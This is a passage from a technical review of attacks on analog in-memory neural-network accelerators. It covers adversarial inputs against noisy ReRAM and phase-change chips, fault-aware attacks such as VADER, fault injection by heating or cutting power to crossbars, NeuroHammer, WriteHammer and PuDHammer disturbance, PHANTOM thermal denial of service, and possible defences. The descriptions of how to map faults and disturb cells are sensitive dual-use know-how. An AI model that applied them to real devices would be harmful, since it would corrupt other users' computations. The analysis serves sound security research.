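An attacker who works in ordinary software computes only $\nabla_x I_{\text{ideal}}$. If that gradient is 0.3 for some pixel and the gradient of $\gamma$ is 0.5, the true gradient is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, and the attacker moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

Security researchers call this gradient obfuscation. The attacker's gradients poorly reflect the network's real behaviour, so the attack is harder to compute. Harmful inputs may still exist, and an attacker with better gradients, or a method that needs none, may find them.

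### The simulations of 2020

Bhattacharjee and Panda simulated two image classifiers on crossbars of up to 64 by 64 cells. They measured adversarial loss, which is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under attack. With PGD at $\epsilon=2/255$ on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes), one network's adversarial loss was 83.66 percentage points in software and 70.28 on the largest crossbars.

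This measure makes hardware that starts out less accurate look more robust. If an attack takes one network from 90% accuracy to 0% and another from 75% to 0%, the second has a smaller loss, although neither now classifies anything correctly. Bhattacharjee and Panda also report that on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the crossbar networks' losses levelled off as PGD grew stronger. They see this as resilience, but a loss can also level off because little accuracy is left.

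They then computed the attacks on the simulated crossbar itself. PGD did less damage, and the loss on the largest crossbars fell to 67.92 points. Knowing more about the crossbar cannot weaken the best available attack, because an attacker who can model the crossbar can still use the software attack. The result suggests that their PGD made poor use of the crossbar's gradients, and it is little evidence about whether harmful inputs had become rarer.

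Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested more directly whether the advantage holds against an informed attacker. They simulated three ReRAM crossbars, using a small neural network trained on circuit simulations to predict each column's current. In the least accurate crossbar, currents averaged 26% below their ideal values, which lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.44% to 88.34%.

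The table gives accuracy under attack for that crossbar. The white-box attacker knows all the weights. The black-box attacker trains substitute networks on the victim's outputs and attacks those networks. An informed attacker uses a matching crossbar to run the forward computation in the white-box attack, or to collect the outputs in the black-box attack.

| Attack and images | Digital hardware | Crossbar, uninformed attacker | Crossbar, informed attacker |
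|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White-box PGD, 1/255, CIFAR-10 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| White-box PGD, 2/255, CIFAR-10 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| White-box PGD, 1/255, CIFAR-100 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| White-box PGD, 1/255, ImageNet | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |
| Black-box PGD, 4/255, CIFAR-10 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

In the first row, the crossbar gains 35 points against an uninformed attacker and 9 against an informed one. On ImageNet, the gain almost disappears, and the crossbar does far worse than digital hardware against the informed black-box attacker. The informed white-box attack calculated derivatives as if the crossbar were ideal, so a better attack might have removed more of the remaining 9 points.

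Gradient obfuscation can't be the whole explanation, because the crossbar also resisted Square, an attack that uses no gradients. Square makes random changes to an image, keeps those that increase the loss and stops once the network misclassifies it. When the attacker built the images on digital hardware with up to 1,000 queries each, accuracy fell to 9.29% on the digital hardware but only to 71.18% on the crossbar. Square's stopping rule probably leaves many images just past the point where the digital network's classification changes, and the crossbar's errors move that point. The crossbar's advantage disappeared when Roy and colleagues let the attacker query a matching crossbar. In that test, which used a crossbar with smaller errors, accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 67.5% on digital hardware. They allowed only 30 queries per image because simulation was slow, so an attacker with more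 queries would probably do more damage to both.

An attacker with a mistaken model of the hardware can do less damage than one who ignores the hardware. Against the most accurate of the three crossbars, an attack that ignored the hardware reduced accuracy to 17.56%, while one that assumed the least accurate crossbar reduced it only to 43.45%. A manufacturer can therefore gain some protection by keeping the circuit secret, but only while attackers cannot obtain or measure a similar chip. Roy and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 paper with the words "obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security" in its title.

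### Measurements on a phase-change chip

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) extends the study of adversarial robustness from simulation to a real chip, IBM's HERMES Project Chip. The chip has 64 cores of 256 by 256 cells and holds about 4.2 million weights. Each weight uses four phase-change devices, two for its positive side and two for its negative side. The network was ResNet9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

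They compared five versions of this network: the original in software, a software version retrained with simulated weight noise, a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, a simulation of the analog chip, and the chip itself. Clean accuracy was 88.42% for the original and 84.31% on the chip. They attacked each version with PGD, Square and OnePixel, which alters only one or a few pixels.

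They measure the success rate only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which avoids the problem with adversarial loss. They checked this on the software network during training. As its accuracy rose from 64% to 88%, the success rate of one PGD attack stayed between 85% and 86%.

All three attacks succeeded least often on the chip. The original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained version and then the digital accelerator. Part of the improvement therefore came from training with noise, which Joksas and colleagues also found to help against altered inputs, and part came from the hardware. However, the comparison slightly favoured the chip, because the researchers computed its attacks on a simulation of it, while they computed the attacks on every other version using that version itself.

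To find out which noise was responsible, the researchers simulated one source at a time, adjusting each so that it reduced accuracy by the same 5%. Noise added to the column outputs protected the network better than noise in the weights. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while output noise does not. The protection was the same whether the noise occurred once, when the chip was programmed, or anew in every computation. But an attacker with access to the chip can measure noise that stays fixed after programming.

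Lammie and colleagues tried such an attack. Their attacker has full access to the chip and records the inputs and outputs of each crossbar over 2,000 multiplications. The attacker then looks for the conductances $\hat{G}$ that best explain the measured outputs $\tilde{y}_b$ for the inputs $x_b$:

$$\hat{G}=\arg\min_{G}\sum_{b}\lVert G x_b-\tilde{y}_b\rVert_2$$

With these estimates, the attacker builds a software copy of the network and computes gradients on it, while the chip supplies the outputs and the inputs to each layer. On 1,000 images, these attacks worked better than attacks computed on the general simulation. They still worked less well than attacks prepared and tested on the digital accelerator, so measuring the chip removed only some of the chip's advantage.

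The informed attacker gained more in the simulations by Roy and colleagues than on the phase-change chip, perhaps because the errors differ in kind. The simulated crossbar makes the same error every time it gets the same input, so an attacker can learn it. Some of the chip's noise changes with every pass. An attacker can reduce random noise by averaging repeated measurements, and the attack on the chip did this when estimating the conductances. The published description of the method includes no averaging of the gradient over repeated passes of the same image. Until someone tries that, the chip's remaining advantage may partly reflect how much effort the attacker made.

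The attack is difficult in practice. It is slow because each step depends on the result of the one before, and the conductances drift while it runs. The finished images also suit only the chip on which the attacker made them. This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants to fool a million devices with one image, but it might not be for someone with a single valuable target.

Larger networks have been tested only in simulation. RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, is far too big for the chip. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 86.20% in software to 81.96% on the simulated chip, and attacks that altered the text succeeded less often. Engineers are trying to remove the noise that provides this protection, and Lammie and colleagues expect robustness to decline as the noise is reduced. In their simulations,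 weight noise that lowered accuracy by only 1% or 2.5% gave much less protection than the chip did.

The study covers only altered inputs and leaves data poisoning and destabilizing physical attacks to future work. The two simulation studies from 2020 did not test either.

### When the attacker knows where the faults are

The same hardware errors can help an attacker who measures them. Lv and colleagues, who designed EFI, also designed an input attack called VADER. They began with networks that had undergone adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial inputs to the training set. Under ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, such a network was 49.68% accurate in software but only 30.90% accurate with simulated ReRAM variation. The other studies found the opposite. Accuracy may have dropped here because adversarial training had hardened one particular set of weights, and the variation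 changed those weights. But the ReRAM version was also 6 points more accurate on clean images, so the extra training that made it tolerate variation may have changed its robustness too.

VADER starts from a PGD image and a map of the cells that deviate from their targets. It computes the gradient for each pixel twice, once with the intended weights and once with the deviating ones, and subtracts. In a one-layer network with score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for pixel $i$ is $w_i$ in software and $w_i+\theta_i$ on the chip, where $\theta_i$ here is the error in that weight. The difference is $\theta_i$, so the pixel with the largest difference feeds the weight with the largest error. VADER alters that pixel, then others, until the network gives a wrong answer, up to a limit of ten.

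In simulation, VADER succeeded almost every time against networks that resisted ordinary PGD. A version that chose its pixels by the software gradient, without information about the faults, did only slightly better than PGD, so most of VADER's advantage came from using the fault locations.

### Making the faults first

*Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* (2022) combines VADER with fault injection. It assumes an attacker who physically possesses the device, knows the whole model and can read individual cells. Every ReRAM chip leaves the factory with some stuck or inaccurate cells, which owners usually tolerate because they hardly affect accuracy. The attacker finds these cells and alters pixels to exploit them, injecting more faults if the chip has too few natural ones.

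The study proposes two ways of doing this, and neither requires a laser or precise aim. One is to heat the chip, which makes its conductances vary more. The other exploits designs that spread a weight over several cells and can switch off the crossbars for the lowest bits to save energy. For example, a 6-bit weight of 27, which is 011011 in binary, is stored as 01, 10 and 11 in three 2-bit cells. If the attacker cuts power to the crossbar with the last pair, the weight drops to 24. Every weight in the layer loses between 0 and 3. The study calls both kinds of damage soft faults because the cells shift or lose precision without getting stuck.

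The researchers simulated an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. They used 500 test images and 20 random sets of faults for each setting. Their baseline was the fault model from the original VADER work, in which each weight occupies one cell and a faulty weight jumps to the largest positive or negative value in its layer. They compared this with five attack models that describe the hardware in more detail.

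| Attack model | Assumed faults | Result of the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cell of a pair stuck high or low | Weaker than the baseline |
| 2 | Normally distributed variation in every cell | Lowest accuracy 49.4%, compared with 60.5% for the baseline |
| 3 | Stuck cells clustered by heat or electric fields | Weaker than with evenly spread faults |
| 4 | Lowest-bit crossbars switched off | Effective |
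| 5 | Faults in some layers only | Faults in the convolutional layers alone do about as much as faults in every layer |

The paper's conclusion calls 49.4% an improvement in attack success, but its results section reports it as the accuracy left after the attack. The gain over the baseline is therefore 11.1 percentage points.

The faults alone hardly lowered accuracy, and they hardly strengthened ordinary PGD images. As with VADER, the attack needs an accurate map of the faults. It was less effective when the attacker assumed the baseline fault model but the chip used pairs of cells, or when the attacker mapped only some layers of a chip that had faults in all of them. The convolutional layers, where faults helped most, hold less than 1% of the network's weights, so mapping would be much quicker if the attacker could confine the faults to them.

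Heat spreads unevenly through a stacked array, so the faults it causes may cluster, and the study found that clustered faults make the attack less effective. Those results concern stuck cells and may not hold for small shifts in conductance. The researchers also did not heat a chip. They chose the fault rates and variation for the simulation and did not measure what a given temperature would produce.

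VADER's altered pixels can also be easy to spot, because the attack may turn a black pixel white and leave a visible gap in a digit's stroke. An improved version limits the change to each pixel and alters 20 pixels instead of 10. It raised the attack's success by up to 19.9%.

### Why robustness to inputs does not carry over

Even in one layer, the damage from altered inputs and the damage from altered weights depend on different quantities. If the score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, changing every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can lower it by as much as $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, while changing every weight by at most $\eta$ can lower it by as much as $\eta\sum_i |x_i|$. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, all at half brightness, and the network has ten weights of 0.1 and ninety of zero. The score is 0.5. Lowering every pixel by a tenth of full brightness reduces the score to 0.4. Lowering every weight by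 a tenth of the largest weight reduces it to zero, because the ninety weights that were zero become negative and cancel the contribution of the other ten.

Adversarial training, or training against altered inputs, limits the first kind of damage. Lv and colleagues directly tested whether it also limits the second by using EFI to attack networks trained this way. EFI still produced the chosen wrong label with the simulated chip's variation present.

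Hardware noise protects against altered inputs mainly because the attacker's small, computed change no longer closely matches the network on the chip. An attacker who heats a cell or cuts power to a crossbar doesn't need such a match. An attacker who poisons the training data can teach the network to respond strongly to a chosen pattern, and noise is less likely to disturb a strong response. Training the network to tolerate the chip's noise may also make the poisoned behaviour more reliable.

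## Repeated writes that disturb other cells: NeuroHammer and WriteHammer

RowHammer is an attack on DRAM in which a program repeatedly accesses its own data to corrupt data it has no permission to change. Each access to a row of DRAM cells slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. The memory controller regularly refreshes that charge, but a program that accesses one row often enough between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. As Staudigl and colleagues recount, Kim and colleagues described the effect in 2014, and Seaborn and colleagues then used it to take over a typical laptop. Their program flipped a bit in a page table, which records where in physical memory a program's data sits, and so gained access to the whole memory. They first had to work out which addresses were close together on the chip, and they had to keep flushing the processor's cache so that every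 access reached the DRAM.

A write to one ReRAM cell produces heat and puts a voltage on the cells that share its wires, so it can disturb other cells even though ReRAM stores no charge. NeuroHammer, the attack that Staudigl and colleagues simulated, combines the heat and the voltage. WriteHammer, a later attack, relies mainly on the voltage.

### How NeuroHammer flips a bit

The simulated crossbar is a passive 5-by-5 array, and the attacker writes to the middle cell. The attacker first switches this cell to its low-resistance state, so that it passes as much current as possible, and then sends it a long series of 1.05-volt pulses. Under the half-voltage scheme, each pulse also puts half that voltage on the adjacent victim cell.

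The current heats the conducting filament inside the attacked cell, and some of that heat reaches the victim. The half voltage also warms the victim slightly.

Heat makes the victim easier to switch, because the defects that form its filament move exponentially faster as the temperature rises. In a hot cell, each pulse at half the write voltage slightly lowers the filament's resistance, until the bit flips. The diagonal neighbours also warm up, but they keep their values because they have no voltage across them.

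Staudigl and colleagues calculate the temperature of the cell at row $i$ and column $j$ as

$$T_{ij} = T_0 + R_{th}\,P\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $T_0$ is the ambient temperature and $P$ is the power that the attacked cell turns into heat. The thermal resistance $R_{th}$ is the attacked cell's temperature rise per watt, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the fraction of that rise that reaches the other cell. To find each $\alpha_{ij}$, they simulated heat flow through the crossbar at several write voltages and fitted a straight line to each cell's temperature against $P$.

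Suppose, for illustration, that the attacked cell dissipates 100 microwatts, $R_{th}$ is 5 million kelvin per watt and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0.1. The attacked cell becomes 500 °C hotter than its surroundings and the neighbour 50 °C hotter, so on a chip at 27 °C the neighbour would reach 77 °C. The circuit simulation adds up the heat from all surrounding cells, so an attacker who can write to several cells around a victim should be able to heat it more.

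With the chip at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C) and 50 nanometres between electrodes, longer pulses flipped cells after fewer repetitions. When the researchers varied the spacing from 10 to 90 nanometres, closer cells flipped sooner, so the problem is likely to get worse as manufacturers pack cells more densely. A higher ambient temperature also greatly reduced the number of pulses needed to flip a cell.

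The simulation treats each cell as storing one bit, which suits ordinary memory better than an analog accelerator. In the bit-sliced design described earlier, pushing a cell in the highest slice from level 0 to level 3 would add 192 to an 8-bit weight. An analog accelerator could give wrong results well before a full flip, because the victim cell's conductance changes gradually. Damaging a neural network may therefore take fewer pulses than flipping a bit, but Staudigl and colleagues did not run a neural network.

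The attacker also needs permission to write to the victim's crossbar. That is plausible if ReRAM replaces DRAM as main memory, where many programs share an array. Staudigl and colleagues expect RowHammer attacks to carry over in this scenario. It is less plausible for an accelerator that loads its weights once and then only runs inference, because sending inputs to such a chip never triggers a write. On-chip training involves far more writes, but an attacker would still need some way to concentrate them on chosen cells.

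### Transistors and whole computers

The follow-up study, *It's Getting Hot in Here*, also examined different patterns of memory access. It found that NeuroHammer still works in 1T1R crossbars, which is somewhat surprising because the attack needs voltage as well as heat, and a switched-off transistor removes most of the voltage from its cell. A flip in such an array probably requires either more heat or a victim cell whose transistor is on during the attacker's write. How well transistors protect a chip would then depend on how its designers connect the transistors' control lines.

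Other simulations study what a flipped bit does to a computer. Semiconductor Engineering's *NeuroHammer Attacks on ReRAM-Based Memories* describes NVM-Flip, a 2024 paper that introduces a simulator called NVgem5. The simulator inserts NeuroHammer-style bit flips into the main memory or cache of a simulated computer. In one experiment, a single wrong bit in the cache leaked the computer's secret key for RSA digital signatures. This is strong evidence that one flip can matter, but it isn't evidence that an attacker could cause one, because the simulator inserts the flip directly. The experiment also targeted a cryptographic program, in which one wrong bit can be disastrous, while a neural network may well tolerate the same fault.

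### WriteHammer and the half voltage

WriteHammer disturbs a cell through repeated writes, without needing to heat it from a neighbouring cell. Joardar and Chakrabarty, in *Attacking ReRAM-based Architectures using Repeated Writes* (2023), point out that the half voltage meant to limit stray currents reaches cells far from the one being written. One half-voltage pulse does almost nothing to a cell, but a long series of them can move its filament.

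They say that an attacker with access to a single row can compromise any cell in the crossbar. Under the half-voltage scheme, this is true only if the attacker can write to every column of that row. Repeated writes to one cell stress the other cells in its column, however far away they are, but cells that share neither its row nor its column have no voltage across them. The attacker would therefore have to move along the row, hammering one column at a time. At 4 milliseconds per column, this would take about half a second in a crossbar with 128 columns. If the controller writes a whole row at once, the attacker could stress all the columns together.

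Joardar and Chakrabarty simulated a passive crossbar of 128 by 128 hafnium-oxide cells with a write voltage of 2 volts, so the victim cells received 1 volt. Each attack lasted 4 milliseconds, or 200,000 clock cycles at 50 MHz. They mostly used RESET pulses, which raise a cell's resistance by widening the gap between the end of the filament and the opposite electrode. SET pulses have the opposite polarity and narrow the gap.

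| Chip temperature | Victim's starting gap | Resistance after 4 ms of RESET pulses | Resulting loss of conductance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 °C | 0.8 nm | Up 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 75 °C | 0.8 nm | Up 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 100 °C | 0.8 nm | Up 30% | 23% |
| 75 °C | 0.2 nm | Almost 3.5 times the starting value | About 71% |
| 75 °C | 1.6 nm | No noticeable change | None |

In the two-cell column from the earlier fault-model example, a 6.3% loss in the larger cell would leave the converter's output at 7. A 23% loss would lower it to 6, and a 71% loss would lower it to 3, enough to make the example network choose the wrong class. A real attack would also stress every other cell in the column in the same direction, so their errors would add up.

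The 0.15% drift at room temperature comes from a simulation of only 4 milliseconds. At the same rate, one second of hammering would raise the resistance by more than a third. That figure is an upper estimate, because the drift would probably slow as the gap widened. Still, the simulation does not show that a cool chip is safe from an attacker with more time.

#### Why the stored data matters

RESET pulses push the filament's defects towards one electrode. If the gap is narrow, the defects still have room to move, and the resistance can rise a lot. At 1.6 nanometres, the gap is at the model's maximum, so further RESET pulses have no effect. In the same model, SET pulses cause the most drift in cells with wide gaps.

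An attacker who knows roughly what the array contains can therefore choose the more damaging type of pulse. Joardar and Chakrabarty give the example of graph data, which is vulnerable to SET pulses because it consists mostly of zeros stored as high resistance. The same applies to neural networks in designs that store small weights as low conductances, where SET pulses would affect most of the cells and RESET pulses would mainly weaken the few large weights.

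Joardar and Chakrabarty repeated the attack on a model of titanium-oxide cells. Temperature hardly changed the effect of RESET pulses, which raised resistance by 17% to 19% at both 45 and 75 °C. At 45 °C, SET pulses changed the resistance by 28% when the gap was 6 nanometres but by only 4% when it was 8 nanometres, whereas in the hafnium-oxide model they had the largest effect on wide gaps. The attack is evidently not limited to one material, but an attacker would need to know which kind of cell the chip uses.

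#### Why balanced pulses cancel

Because SET and RESET use opposite voltages, a SET pulse undoes part of the drift from a RESET pulse. The drift was largest with RESET pulses alone, smaller with one SET for every nine RESETs, and almost zero with equal numbers of each. This may explain why ordinary use does little damage, since a program that stores varied data sends both kinds of pulse.

Joardar and Chakrabarty suggest that an attacker could mix in some SET pulses to avoid detection. This would only work against a monitor that checks for long runs of identical writes. The SET pulses would make the attack easier to detect with a monitor that counts all writes to a row, because they cancel some of the drift and the attacker needs extra writes to make up for it.

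### Whether NeuroHammer needs a very hot chip

Joardar and Chakrabarty present WriteHammer as the more practical attack, partly because they say NeuroHammer needs temperatures above 100 °C, which could damage the device first. The NeuroHammer paper doesn't support this, because bits flip in its experiments on pulse length and electrode spacing, which both assume an ambient temperature of 300 kelvin (about 27 °C). The attacked cell becomes very hot, but the rest of the chip can stay near room temperature. In the illustration above, even the victim cell stays below 100 °C.

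Joardar and Chakrabarty also tested whether an attack like RowHammer could explain their results. They simulated capacitive coupling, in which a changing voltage on one wire induces a voltage on the next, but did not include heat from neighbouring cells. With coupling of up to 100 femtofarads, the victim's resistance drifted by 0.15%, the same as with no coupling. It drifted by 3.69% at 1,000 femtofarads, but they estimate that a real crossbar of this size has only about 10. This is a good reason to rule out capacitive coupling as the cause of WriteHammer, but the test provides little evidence about NeuroHammer, which depends on heat and the half voltage.

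Both attacks gradually disturb a cell with half the write voltage, and both work faster when the cell is hot. WriteHammer's simulations assume that the whole chip is hot, while in NeuroHammer the attacker heats the victim cell locally. The large drift that WriteHammer's simulations show at 75 and 100 °C therefore makes NeuroHammer somewhat more plausible, although the two studies used different cells and voltages.

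### Evidence from physical crossbars

No published work appears to demonstrate either attack on a physical crossbar, though Staudigl and colleagues planned such a demonstration as future work. Staudigl's doctoral thesis, *Towards trustworthy neuromorphic computing* (2025), presents NeuroHammer and a circuit board that can run computations on real memristor crossbars. The thesis describes the board as a tool for evaluating reliability and does not claim to have reproduced NeuroHammer with it.

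Researchers have, however, measured heat from one cell affecting another. Al-Mamun and Orlowski (2020), in *Performance Degradation of Nanofilament Switching Due to Joule Heat Dissipation*, built ReRAM crossbars whose cells form copper filaments. They programmed cells so weakly that the cells became unstable after an average of 12.7 switching cycles, which made them sensitive to heat. After the researchers repeatedly switched one cell, its nearest neighbour lasted at most three cycles, while the third and fourth neighbours lasted 9 to 11.

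The heat travelled mainly along the metal wires, which conduct it far better than the oxide between them. It also reached cells that shared no wire with the heated one if the cells in between were switched on, because their copper filaments carried heat too. How far heat spreads therefore depends partly on the data in the array, which a model based only on the distance between cells leaves out.

A later study, *Analysis of the Electrical ReRAM Device Degradation Induced by Thermal Cross-Talk* (Al-Mamun, Chakraborty and Orlowski, 2023), compared crossbars with different electrodes and found that the electrodes' thermal properties and shape predicted how much neighbouring cells degraded. It also reports that heat can erase a neighbouring cell whose filament is fragile. In some cases the filament recovered by itself after a few tens of seconds. In an analog accelerator, such a cell would cause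 wrong results until it recovered, and any later inspection would miss the fault.

These experiments differ from NeuroHammer in scale, timing and effect. The wires were 5 to 35 micrometres wide, and neighbouring lines were at least 150 micrometres apart, more than 1,600 times the largest spacing in the NeuroHammer simulations. Each heating pulse lasted several seconds, and the researchers needed nearly a minute to move their probes by hand. The heat broke filaments and erased stored bits, whereas in NeuroHammer heat and voltage together push a cell towards low resistance. Al-Mamun and Orlowski expect the problem to be worse in nanometre-sized arrays, even with nanosecond pulses, but they did not measure such arrays.

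Work on smaller devices also supports the idea that heat spreads. StorageNewsletter's *Experimentally Calibrated Electro-Thermal Modeling of Temperature Dynamics in Memristors* describes a study that mapped hot spots in working tantalum-oxide devices, used the measurements to calibrate a thermal model and demonstrated heat spreading between memristors in an array. *Thermal Crosstalk Analysis in ReRAM Passive Crossbar Arrays* (2024) finds a similar effect in simulation and reports that heat in dense crossbars can shorten how long cells keep their data. So the heating step in NeuroHammer has reasonable experimental support. Nobody seems to have tested the next step, in which half the write voltage flips the warmed cell, as part of an attack on a physical array.

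### Measured disturbance in DRAM that computes

The evidence is much stronger for DRAM. *PuDHammer* (Yüksel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) tested 316 DDR4 chips from four manufacturers to find out whether using DRAM for computation makes RowHammer worse. Ordinary accesses open one row at a time, while in-memory operations open several rows together or in quick succession so that their cells can share charge. Repeating these operations flipped bits in nearby rows much sooner than repeating ordinary accesses did.

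One such operation copies a row by opening the source and then quickly opening the destination. In chips from SK Hynix, the first bit flipped after as few as 447 copies, about one fourteenth of the lowest count for RowHammer. The lowest count fell by a smaller factor for the other manufacturers, ranging from 3.28 for Samsung to 1.18 for Micron. Across all four manufacturers, 99% of the tested rows had a bit flip sooner with copying than with RowHammer.

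Opening several rows at the same time, which DRAM can use for logic operations such as AND and OR, was far more damaging. The number of operations needed to flip a bit was as low as 26, and up to 158.58 times lower than with RowHammer. However, only the SK Hynix chips opened several rows at once in these tests. The other chips may ignore commands that break the normal timing rules so badly.

As in WriteHammer, temperature and stored data made a large difference. When the researchers heated the chips from 50 to 80 °C, the average number of simultaneous operations before a flip fell to about a third. The choice of data changed the average by a factor of up to 57.8. DRAM stores charge and ReRAM moves atoms or defects, so the physical cause must be different, and these measurements cannot confirm the ReRAM simulations. They do show that real memory chips can become easier to disturb when used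 to compute.

The damage may not require an attacker. Yüksel and colleagues cite a design in which one 8-bit multiplication takes 663 operations that either copy a row or open several rows at once. If enough of these operations fall on the same rows between refreshes, an ordinary program could corrupt nearby data. The tested chips were not designed for computation, though, and the researchers got them to compute by breaking the manufacturers' timing rules. A chip designed for computation could include protection against this damage.

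Many DRAM chips already have a protection called Target Row Refresh, which tries to identify heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. In one SK Hynix module, it removed 99.89% of the flips caused by RowHammer but only 15.62% of those caused by opening several rows at once. Two commands can open up to 32 rows, and the mechanism probably tracks only the two addresses in those commands. It also acts only when the controller sends a refresh command, and in this module 156 activations fit between two such commands, so bits that flip after 26 operations flip before it acts.

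### Write limits, refresh and transistors

A ReRAM controller could count writes and step in before the drift becomes serious. Counting writes to each cell would not be enough, because the victims of WriteHammer are cells that nobody is writing to. The half-voltage scheme offers a cheaper way to keep track of them. If $R_i$ is the number of writes to row $i$, $C_j$ the number to column $j$ and $w_{ij}$ the number to the cell where they cross, the cell has received the half voltage

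$$H_{ij} = R_i + C_j - 2w_{ij}$$

times. The sum $R_i + C_j$ is never lower than this, so a controller with 128 row counters and 128 column counters could safely monitor all 16,384 cells. Choosing the limit is harder, since the same number of writes caused 0.15% drift at 25 °C and 30% at 100 °C. A limit that is safe for a hot chip would interrupt a cool one unnecessarily, unless the controller also measures temperature.

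ReRAM cells wear out with repeated writes, which also limits these attacks. Joardar and Chakrabarty assume that the attacker is willing to destroy the hammered cell to damage the others. This makes sense for WriteHammer, since the controller may keep applying the half voltage even after the hammered cell dies and writes to it fail. NeuroHammer needs current through the hammered cell to produce heat, so the attack would end if that cell stopped conducting.

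A controller could also read each cell before writing and skip any write that would not change its value. An attacker could then no longer repeat the same pulse on a two-state cell and would have to alternate between SET and RESET, whose effects nearly cancel in WriteHammer. Alternating writes would still produce heat, and Al-Mamun and Orlowski used them to heat their cells. Cells with many levels are harder to protect this way because an attacker might raise the conductance in several small steps and lower it in one.

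DRAM controllers normally refresh every cell within 64 milliseconds, but non-volatile memory has no such routine. Rewriting an accelerator's weights would repair drift and flipped bits, provided the owner keeps a correct copy elsewhere. Rewriting them every 4 milliseconds would write each cell more than 21 million times per day, which would quickly use up the endurance of many ReRAM cells. Rewriting an array only when its counters reach a limit makes more sense. Each rewrite would do little harm, because one pass over a 128 by 128 array exposes each cell to the half voltage only 254 times, assuming one pulse per cell.

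Counting can also add substantial overhead. The DRAM industry's newest defence keeps a counter for every row and refreshes the neighbours of any row that reaches a threshold. Yüksel and colleagues adapted it to in-memory computing, where one operation may have to update 32 counters. Updating them one after another would block part of the memory for about 1.5 microseconds, while updating them all at once needs extra circuits. In simulations of 60 mixed workloads, the adapted defence had an average performance overhead of 48.26%. In *Memory-Centric Computing*, Yüksel, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that DRAM designed for computing needs new defences. The ReRAM counters above would probably add less overhead, since a write to one cell updates only two of them, but none of the researchers cited here has evaluated such a design against either attack.

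An access transistor in every cell addresses WriteHammer more directly, because it makes the half voltage unnecessary. Transistors are a less reliable defense against NeuroHammer, because simulations have shown flips in 1T1R crossbars. Wider spacing between cells would reduce the heating, but fewer cells would fit on the chip.

The simplest protection may be to control who shares an array. Yüksel and colleagues propose confining DRAM computation to a small group of rows and refreshing those rows about every 20 operations. In a ReRAM accelerator, the half voltage travels only along the wires of the crossbar being written. Giving each customer separate crossbars would therefore stop one customer from using WriteHammer on another, although heat could still spread between their crossbars.

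## Heat from another user's workload: PHANTOM

Heat spreads between separate crossbars because they share the same silicon and heat sink. In PHANTOM, an attack that Bommana and colleagues simulated, one tenant runs a high-power network that warms a neighbouring tenant's tiles and changes their conductances. The attacker only has to load the network once and send it inputs, without repeatedly writing to any cells.

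The attack is a denial of service. The victim's network still produces outputs, but more of them are wrong, and the attacker can't choose which ones.

### From weights and inputs to heat

The heat from one cell is its voltage times its current, or $V \times VG = V^2G$ watts. Adding up the cells in each row, which share the voltage $V_i$, and then the rows, gives the power of the whole crossbar:

$$P=\sum_i V_i^2\sum_j G_{ij}$$

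A tenant controls both parts of this formula, because inputs set the voltages and weights set the conductances. In the 8-bit design described earlier, an input of 255 keeps its row on for all eight cycles, and a weight of 255 puts all four of its cells at the highest conductance.

Suppose an ordinary network keeps its rows on half the time, and its cells range from 1 to 20 units of conductance with an average of 10.5. Keeping every row on all the time doubles the power. Setting every cell to 20 as well raises the power to about 3.8 times the original.

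The chip's total power rises by less, because the converters and digital circuits also use energy. Andrulis, Emer and Sze say in *RAELLA* that the high energy use of ADCs limits the efficiency of these accelerators. If the crossbars account for a quarter of a tile's power, multiplying their power by 3.8 raises the tile's total by only 70%. Bommana and colleagues include the other circuits, using figures from ISAAC, a 2016 accelerator design. In a design whose converters use a larger share of the power, the attack would raise the total by less.

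The simplest way to get from power to temperature is $T=T_0+P R_{th}$, which Chakraborty, Bunnam and colleagues use in *HotReRAM*, a simulator for ReRAM caches. It has the same form as the NeuroHammer formula for a single cell. On a chip with many tiles, each tile also receives heat from the others:

$$T_k=T_0+\sum_m R_{km}P_m$$

Here $R_{km}$ is how many kelvins tile $k$ warms for each watt that tile $m$ uses. If 50 attacking tiles each draw an extra 0.1 watts, and each watt warms the victim's tile by an average of 4 K, the victim's tile becomes 20 K hotter. No single attacking tile has to get very hot if the attacker has enough of them. Bommana and colleagues calculated this warming with HotSpot, an established thermal simulator that uses the chip's floor plan and each tile's power.

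### From heat to wrong sums

In many ReRAM cells, the high-conductance state behaves somewhat like a metal, which conducts less well when hot. PHANTOM's temperature model assumes that the highest conductance, $G_{\text{ON}}$, falls in a straight line while the lowest, $G_{\text{OFF}}$, stays the same:

$$G_{\text{ON}}(T)=\big(20-0.1\,(T-300)\big)\,G_{\text{OFF}}\qquad 300\le T\le 400$$

The ON/OFF ratio is therefore 20 at 300 K (27 °C) and 10 at 400 K (127 °C). At 350 K it is $20-0.1\times 50=15$, so a fully conducting cell has lost a quarter of its conductance.

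With two bits per cell, the chip divides the conductance range from 1 to 20 units into three steps of 6.33 units. A cell at the top level normally adds three steps to its column's sum. At 350 K its conductance is 15 units, which is 14 above the lowest level, so it adds about 2.2 steps. If a column has 40 such cells and all their rows are on, its sum should be 120 steps but comes out at about 88.

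The damage can be worse in designs that add a constant, such as 128, to every weight. A weight of zero is then stored as 128. If heat removes 10% of every stored value, that 128 drops to about 115, but the digital logic still subtracts 128, which leaves about −13. Every weight in the tile shrinks by 10% and shifts down by about 13. The shifts all have the same sign, so they add up along the column.

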